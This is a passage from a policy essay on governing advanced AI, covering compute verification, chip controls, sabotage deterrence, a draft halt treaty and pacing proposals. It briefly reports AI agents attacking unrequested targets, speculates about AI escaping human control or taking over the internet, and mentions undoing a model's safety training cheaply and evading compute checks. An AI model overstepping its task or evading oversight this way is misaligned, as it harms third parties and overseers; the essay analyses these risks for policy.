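
A developer can also keep training records that inspectors later check by sampling. During training, the developer regularly saves the state of the model and gives inspectors a hash of each saved state, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors then choose stretches of training at random, rerun them from one saved state to the next, and check whether the results match.

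*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for customers who pay a company to adapt or run a model and want proof that it did the work. Each block can be checked separately, so many machines can share the checking. The results only have to match approximately, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. A careful cheat might therefore hide small changes within that tolerance.

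Suppose a training run has 10,000 blocks and the developer falsified 1% of them. Rerunning 300 random blocks would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false block, using 3% of the original computing. If the developer falsified only one block, the chance would be 3%. Sampling cannot find a training run that is missing from the records, so inspectors must also account for what every chip was doing.

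They would probably need to visit for that. Under the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient, governments would gather AI chips into monitored buildings with tamper-proof cameras and give inspectors continuing access. If inspectors couldn't resolve a doubt, they could have the chips switched off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests that inspectors could first exclude sites whose chips are too few or too weak for large training runs. Most ordinary processors and home graphics cards would be exempt.

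Site inspection is the closest of these methods to what nuclear inspectors already do, and it has the same weakness, because inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about. Staff might tell them about hidden sites. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews nearly ready to use, although their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are to their employer.

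### Answering one question and hiding the rest

Companies and governments would resist inspections that exposed their models, so inspectors need a way to learn only whether the rules were followed. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that control who can learn what, when they can learn it, and how they can use it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can check a bag for explosives without revealing the bag's other contents.

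Trask et al. identify three obstacles to sharing information for oversight. Someone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Useful facts come bundled with private ones, as when a driver shows a whole licence to prove their age. And an overseer who sees everything must also be overseen. Cryptography can help with the second and third obstacles by letting people calculate an answer from data that none of them can see.

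Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ calculations, and a company trains a model on 40,000 H100s for 60 days. At top speed, the chips could do about 2.1 × 10²⁶ calculations, twice the limit. At 40% of top speed, they would do 8.3 × 10²⁵, which is allowed. Counting chips is therefore not enough, but the company could prove its case without revealing the model:

1. A tamper-resistant meter in each chip counts its calculations and signs the total. The signature shows that the number came from a genuine meter, which Trask and colleagues call input verification.
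2. The company encrypts the 40,000 totals, so that inspectors can't read them (input privacy).
3. A program adds the encrypted totals and compares the sum with 10²⁶. It also produces a mathematical proof that it did this correctly (output verification).
4. Inspectors receive only the answer "under the limit" (output privacy).
5. Nobody can change the question unless both the company and the inspectors approve (flow governance).

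The fifth step matters because if inspectors could ask about any limit, they could locate the company's total within about a thousandth of the possible range using ten yes-or-no questions. The treaty would also have to stop the company from training a model to just under the limit, then continuing as a "new" run. One solution is to have the company declare a hash of the model each run started from, and add that model's total to the run's own.

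The cryptography exists, but no one has yet built meters that rival governments would trust. Even a perfect proof of compliance wouldn't show whether 10²⁶ operations was a sensible limit. Trask and colleagues warn that the same tools could be misused, for example by a company that manipulates people using data it never sees.

### Ways around chip controls

As training methods improve, a limit that covers every dangerous model today will later miss some, and lowering it brings many more sites under inspection. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

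Developers can also split a training run across several sites. Kryś and colleagues distinguish *distributed* training, in which one organization coordinates several distant sites, from *decentralized* training, in which volunteers contribute chips over the internet with nobody in charge. Companies had already used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. Both benefit from methods that let separate groups of chips train for longer before exchanging results, often cutting communication by a factor of 500.

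By 2025 start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. The computers training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only every 38 minutes, which makes it hard to recognize a training run from its traffic. If someone divided 100,000 chips among 100 sites, each site would be too small for satellites to identify reliably. A fully decentralized run would also have no owner whom a government could order to stop.

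But spreading out a training run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. The decentralized models also performed worse than others of their size, though Kryś and colleagues say it is unclear whether that will last. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead because those companies can adopt the same methods and have more chips. Decentralized training therefore makes satellite monitoring and site inspections less effective, but has less effect on a register of chips. It could also benefit people by giving them an alternative to a few dominant companies.

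Chip controls can't stop people from copying a finished model or running a small one at home. Removing a model's safeguards also takes far too little computing power to be caught by a limit on large training runs. Running the largest models for many users still takes many chips, so chip controls could restrict that for a while, but they could do little about one person who needs a single dangerous answer.

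### The "Open-Weight Paradox"

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes argues that restricting access to models may make the world less safe, and that governments should regulate hardware instead. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned about countries that can't train their own models. He notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance. Countries that can't train a model can still download an open-weight one and adapt it without depending on a foreign company.

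If governments cut off that option without offering another, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers in places with weaker rules, where nobody can monitor them. He also points out that closed models can be tampered with too. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, spending less than $0.20 on the company's own retraining service.

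His evidence doesn't fully support this argument. He cites a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools, but that shows workers ignoring their employers, not countries reacting to a ban. OpenAI can close or monitor its retraining service, but nobody can do that for a downloaded model. The smugglers he mentions moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months, which is more than 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Smuggling on that scale is a problem for hardware controls too.

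Gomes proposes three initial rules for chips with the necessary security features. The chips would keep signed records of training runs above a set size, run the most capable models only as approved copies to prevent unauthorized duplication, and lose some of their functions if they did not check in regularly with an authority. The second rule is hard to reconcile with his defence of open weights, because people could not freely download and use a model that runs only as approved copies. The rule would in effect close the strongest models while leaving the weaker ones open.

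He acknowledges that governments could misuse his proposed chip controls to watch legitimate research, hurt a favoured company's competitors or cut off political opponents, and he cites work that considers such "function creep" likely. To prevent this, he wants shutdowns to require approval from several parties, every action to be logged publicly, rules to expire unless renewed, and civil society groups to have a formal role.

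Requiring several cryptographic keys is probably the strongest of these protections. A new American government disabled the PCLOB within days by removing its members, but it couldn't so easily obtain a key held in another country. It could, however, order an American chip company to change its next design. A system that never reads anyone's messages could avoid the surveillance in premise 2 but still bring the centralized power, because its operators could decide who can compute.

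### How long targeted control could last

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 100,000 H100s to train today, and its developers keep both the model and their methods secret. The table shows how many years the number of chips needed would take to fall to various levels. The rates are illustrative, since Koopmanschap and Barten give no yearly figure.

| Chips needed | Falling by half each year | Falling to a third each year | Falling to a tenth each year |
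|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (limit of satellite detection) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 100 (one container) | 10 | 6.3 | 3 |
| 10 (about one server) | 13.3 | 8.4 | 4 |

Satellites would stop being reliable after one to three years. A register of chips could work for longer, perhaps until the ability required only about 100 chips, because a government can still supervise the businesses that own that many. Targeted control could therefore last roughly three to ten years before inspectors would have to watch small companies and then individuals. The fastest column is plausible because Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 needed less than a tenth of GPT-5's training computation, although copying a stronger model's answers may explain part of the difference.

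The period would be much shorter if anyone published the model. Given the present gap between open and closed models, that could happen within months, and chip controls would then have to cover every machine able to run it. The strongest new models should stay controllable for longer, since they will probably still need large clusters. Controls would gradually stop containing each older ability, and society would need defences against it by then.

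All of this assumes that the controls already exist. The sensors have worked only on single chips, the network gateway exists only as a design, and Nvidia's location software covers a small share of the world's chips. If governments took three years to build a working system and the number of chips needed fell tenfold each year, inspectors would start work just as the chips for the dangerous training run could fit inside a container.

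## Whether the proposed middle courses can be carried out as policy

Chip registers and power sensors do nothing until someone with authority decides to use them. Several people have proposed courses between unchecked spread and mass surveillance, and most of their proposals sound sensible. Five tests help to tell a policy from a good intention:

- A named person or body has to carry it out.
- A defined event or measurement tells that body when to act.
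- Outsiders can check who is complying.
- Something stops officials from using their new powers for other purposes.
- It takes effect before the dangerous capability has spread.

The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 passed only two of these tests. The department was clearly the actor, and anyone could see that Anthropic had complied. But the order had no published threshold and little prospect of court review, and other models may already have had the same ability as Fable 5.

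### Suleyman's ten steps

In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs summarize Suleyman's ten steps. He wants an "Apollo program" for AI and biological safety, audits of safety measures, and export controls to gain time. He also wants critics to start building technology themselves, companies to pursue a purpose alongside profit, governments to build and regulate more, and countries to sign an equivalent of the nuclear treaty. Finally, he calls for a culture of safety among developers, a public movement, and for all these efforts to fit together.

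Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They think an international programme on AI safety would be more like trying to end poverty than like the Apollo programme, which had one country behind it and a clear end point. They also complain that the "we" who should carry out the proposals keeps changing, from the authors to engineers, the West and the whole of humanity. Suleyman concedes in the book that "there is no functional 'we' here". Most of his steps therefore depend on a "we" that his ninth step is supposed to create.

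Export controls are an exception, because governments already have officials who run them. But Suleyman gives no measurement that those officials could use to decide when to tighten the controls. He hopes mainly to slow the spread of AI, so he rejects the assumption that it must either spread completely or not at all.

Suleyman's later essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), proposed that Microsoft build AI that is very capable in fields such as medicine but stays within set limits. He wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. This plan does have someone to carry it out, since Suleyman runs the team that would do the work, but it does not bind Microsoft's rivals.

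### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that the AI superpowers are already in it. It also recommends two policies: keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

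They deny premise 2. Governments would guard chips and unreleased model weights, and would have no need to watch the public.

The weak point of deterrence by sabotage is deciding when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everybody can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the decision depends on an estimate of how close the rival is. If a government reviews a rival's harmless project every month and correctly judges it harmless 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm over five years. If two rivals watch each other, the chance rises to 70%. Not every false alarm would lead to an attack, but one that did could start a war.

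Nothing about the threat of sabotage limits how governments use it. A country could call a competitor's ordinary commercial data centre a bid for dominance. Countries that expect sabotage will also bury and scatter their chips, making them harder for inspectors to count. Iran, for example, has become less open since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

### An international halt

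ControlAI, a London campaign group, used Suleyman's phrase for a much stricter plan. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), it proposed that countries prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass national laws that require licences for large training runs and ban AI that improves other AI at machine speed. They would then agree a treaty and set up an international agency.

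The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead it. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to register them and keep them in a monitored building.

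On paper, this is the most complete of the proposals, since it specifies actors, numerical triggers and inspectors. It also reaches furthest into private computing. Home computers would be exempt, but 16 H100s cost around $480,000 and use about as much electricity as 13 homes. The rule would therefore cover many universities and small companies with equipment that satellites could not detect.

MIRI's numbers are reasonably consistent. A group of 16 chips would need about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations. But ten unregistered groups connected over the internet would need only six months, so inspectors would have reason to look at smaller groups too.

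The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because each improvement lets a violator do more with fewer chips. This research is harder to police than hardware because someone can work on an algorithm at home with a notebook and a small computer. Bostrom's story about Szilard shows how poorly a ban on physics would have worked in 1933.

The treaty's limit on training compute is far below what developers use now. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, a model with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters would reach the limit after training on 1.6 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much older Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. The treaty would therefore stop nearly all progress from larger training runs, but models that people have already downloaded would stay in use.

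Supporters of a halt deny that it requires surveillance of the public, but they accept a great deal of central power. They therefore also have to reject part of premise 3 and trust that rival governments sharing control would prevent one another from abusing it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. The first reason applies to a halt by democracies alone but not to a treaty that China has signed and inspectors can verify, although nobody knows whether China would sign.

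### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject premise 1. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, because building and adopting products takes much longer than inventing new methods. They want resilience to be the main defence against catastrophe, and warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, for example by increasing inequality.

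Slow adoption is less reassuring about attackers than about the economy. A hospital has to train staff, satisfy regulators and replace old software before it can rely on a new model, but a criminal can use GLM-5.3 against an out-of-date browser without doing any of that.

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research but still expect people and organizations to set the pace of its effects. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

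Resilience has the great advantage of needing few new powers, but responsibility for it is scattered among software companies, hospitals, DNA suppliers and many others. It also has no natural deadline, though Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes one in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argues that keeping an ability scarce takes increasingly intrusive controls as costs fall. She would instead prepare for its spread during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between the ability's first appearance in a model and its wide availability.

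Today's buffer can be very short. Suppose software companies fix a flaw on the day a new closed model finds it, and users install the fix at a rate that averages 63 days, the industry figure that Landolt and colleagues used. If open-weight models catch up after 93 days, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's latest lag suggests, about 23% of users are still exposed. With a buffer of eight months, the share is about 2%. (The real share would be higher, since nobody fixes every flaw on the first day.)

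Even eight months would allow little preparation against biological threats. A government could order DNA suppliers to screen their customers in that time, but it couldn't fit most public buildings with better ventilation or stockpile vaccines against a pathogen that nobody has seen. These defenses would be ready in time only if governments started years before the dangerous model arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal. That would cost little and be useful whichever premise is false. Commey's list of unmeasured quantities would be a good place to start.

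### Defensive technology first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would also build defences, but he thinks society has to choose which technologies to speed up. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't find the right direction automatically. He calls his approach "d/acc", for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (Buterin, 2025). It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, except that Buterin distrusts any central body that would direct the effort.

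The approach is more a funding priority than a policy, but Buterin has attached two policies to it. One is legal liability, which Coinlive describes as falling on the people who use AI and the companies that deploy or build it. Existing courts could enforce it, and it would create little new power. Liability should make companies more careful about ordinary harm, but it would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, and no company could pay the damages after a large enough disaster.

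Buterin's other policy is a "soft pause" in case liability isn't enough. Large AI chips would run only if they received fresh signatures every week from several international bodies. Withholding the signatures would cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two while people prepared.

The same signatures would work for every chip. Officials could shut down all the chips or none, so they couldn't use the system to ruin one company or favour another. This is a stronger safeguard than the approvals and public logs Gomes proposed for his chip controls, because it rules out selective punishment.

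Officials would hesitate to use an all-or-nothing switch, since it would affect hospitals and banks along with everyone else. Buterin doesn't define what event would justify using it. A 99% cut would leave about 200,000 of the world's 20.2 million AI chips running. If one country owned most of those, it could still carry out a large training run.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticizes a different middle course, which the writer Scott Alexander calls "plan C". Under this plan, the more safety-minded companies would build the strongest AI as fast as they could, pause just before it became too dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin objects that this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases a group decides that it is the good side and speeds up. He would rather judge a strategy by what happens if everybody follows it, and if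 every company trusted itself and followed plan C, they would all race.

Plan C also does badly on the five tests. Companies would have to recognize "the last possible moment" before their rivals caught up, and no outsider could check whether they had judged it honestly or hold them to the pause.

According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin favours open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight, though he says he has only medium confidence in his views. Open access is the hardest of these to reconcile with the hacking experiments, because attackers and defenders get GLM-5.3 on the same day.

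### Slowing the leading companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down for two reasons. First, AI now helps build its successors, and this might outpace people's ability to control it. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in that summer, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

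Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some of this coordination might be illegal. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

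His November essay turned this into the outline of a law. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), government agencies or testers they license would examine the strongest models, and the government could block training runs as well as releases. An agency would set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching safeguards. Parekh says this comes close to requiring a licence to train. The law would give the government much more power than it used against Fable 5, although Amodei wants a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions.

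#### What a waiting period does

The most precise part of the plan is a waiting period, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let an agency lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

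A fixed wait slows fast progress more than slow progress. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each new generation and has to wait before it can start the next. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days, which hardly matters. If AI shortened the work to a week, the same wait would triple the cycle to 21 days. However good the models became, the company could build no more than 26 generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait. (This overstates the effect, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.)

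The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's version is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI is six generations away from escaping human control. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then delay the escape by 84 days. He compares the plan to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

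By the same arithmetic, the waits of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. His company's voluntary rule adds less than three months. Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should accept any delay it can get, whatever its competitors do.

#### Who would set the pace

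The embedded evaluators are modeled on bank supervisors, who work inside the banks they oversee. Evaluators inside a company can check compliance more easily than if they relied on its written promises, but they may still fail to get problems fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had found serious problems but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.

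Another difficulty is that the proposal came from the head of a leading AI company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the think tank Chatham House, takes Amodei's warning seriously but says it should not become a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

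Amodei answers Karpf by proposing a law that would have an agency set the pace. His answer to Krasodomski is weaker, because he wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. China would have to accept limits from a country that is trying to hold it back. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

So far, every measure in force is voluntary. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it created no binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as press ahead, project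 optimism and "police yourselves". OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Its leaders also called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they gave no government the job of enforcing them.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature. Amodei's own plan now depends on political institutions, whose slowness he compared in June to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*).

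### Where the proposals conflict and combine

| Proposal | What it denies | Actor | Trigger | Checks on compliance | Limits on power | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's ten steps | That spread is all or nothing | Only for a few steps | None | Audits | Unclear | Some steps |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Premise 2 | Rival governments | Vague | Spying, chip tracking | None | Not for published weights |
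| MIRI's draft treaty | Premise 2, part of premise 3 | Member states | Numerical | Inspection | Control shared by rivals | Only for future models |
| Resilience | Premise 1 | Scattered | Toner's buffer | Partial | Needs few powers | Better for software than biology |
| d/acc | Premise 1 | Funders, courts, signing bodies | Undefined | Signed chips | Strong | Unknown |
| Amodei's law | That spread is all or nothing | An agency, if Congress creates it | Thresholds not yet set | Embedded evaluators | Defined procedure | Not for foreign open weights |

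Some of these proposals would undermine one another. Threats of sabotage give countries a reason to hide the chips that a treaty would have to count. Buterin wants people everywhere to have good models so that they can defend themselves, while MIRI would stop anyone from training better ones.

Slowing only the companies with closed models would also shorten the adaptation buffer. If they all fell six weeks behind schedule while open-weight developers kept their pace, the present lag of 93 days would shrink to 51. If the closed developers stopped completely, an open-weight model might take the lead in about three months, or later if open-weight developers rely heavily on training their models on closed models' answers. Either way, Amodei's plan needs its international step to slow the spread of AI as well as its progress.

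Other combinations work well. A company that has to wait 90 days before using a new model in its own research could give the model to defenders during that time. If it also held back the public release, and open-weight rivals fell 90 days further behind as a result, the share of users still exposed in the earlier example would drop from 23% to about 5%. Rivals who can build the same thing independently would be delayed less, so the actual share would be somewhere between those two figures.

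Buterin's signatures could also make a treaty less dangerous. If an agency could only switch off everyone's chips at once, including those of the governments that appoint it, a would-be tyrant would gain much less by capturing it than if it could switch off a single country's. MIRI's treaty would also need a more selective measure, because shutting down the world's data centres would be a disproportionate response to a single violator.

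Resilience belongs in any combination, because no other proposal does anything about models that people have already downloaded.

### What the public would accept

In democracies, these policies also need voters to tolerate them. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll, dated September 9, 2026, in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The polling firm is aligned with the Democratic Party, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has accused it of asking leading questions about AI. The poll appeared the day after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, so some of the fear may fade.

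People can fear AI without supporting limits on it, but two polls in 2025 found majority support for limits among American adults. In spring, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI faster, even if it meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose faster development. In autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, polled 2,000 adults and reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure combines people who would wait with people who would ban it forever, so it doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban.

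These questions were about restraining companies, but Americans have been much less willing to let the government monitor everyone. In June 2013, days after the first Snowden stories, the Pew Research Center and *The Washington Post* asked 1,004 adults whether the government should be able to monitor everyone's email and other online activities if officials said this might prevent future terrorist attacks. Forty-five per cent said yes and 52% said no. Support for existing surveillance then fell as people learned more about it. Pew found that the share who approved of the government collecting phone and internet data to fight terrorism dropped from 50% in July 2013 to 40% in January 2014.

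None of these polls measured whether people would show a passport to use a chatbot or accept inspectors in data centres, and they covered only Americans. But they suggest that a policy aimed at a few companies would start with far more support than one aimed at the public. The gap might close after an attack, as Bostrom expects.

### Whether "narrow path" names a policy

Mitcham and Fuchs's criticism was fair when they made it. A minister can't work out which policy to adopt from a phrase that covers both Suleyman's ten steps and ControlAI's 20-year ban. The phrase could describe almost any proposal between the two extremes.

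The best defence of Suleyman is that countries have rarely designed a safety system all at once. Nuclear inspection took shape over forty years, from the founding of the IAEA in 1957 to the Additional Protocol. Nobody in 1946 could have described the final arrangement, and critics could have dismissed any early version as a mere hope. In the United States, Congress created a single federal agency for aviation only in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people.

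Something similar has started to happen with AI. By the end of 2026, American states had passed safety laws, evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, Nvidia was checking the location of some chips, and the Commerce Department had restricted the remote use of others. No single plan produced these measures, and they don't fit together well. The US government's review framework, for example, leaves out open-weight models.

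Piecemeal repair works only if people can still learn from each failure and fix the system before the next one. Aviation met both conditions, and hacking probably does too, since most victims recover. An engineered pandemic might not, so filtering dangerous biology out of training data and screening DNA orders need to be in place before a first disaster shows they are necessary.

The speed of repair is a problem in every field. Illinois will require the first independent audits of large developers in 2028. If open-weight models stay 93 days behind closed models, by the start of that year anyone will be able to download the equivalent of every closed model released before October 2027. Only the Chinese government could legally stop the current leader in open-weight models from publishing its next one, and the government's draft export rules would make licences for open-source releases easier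 to get.
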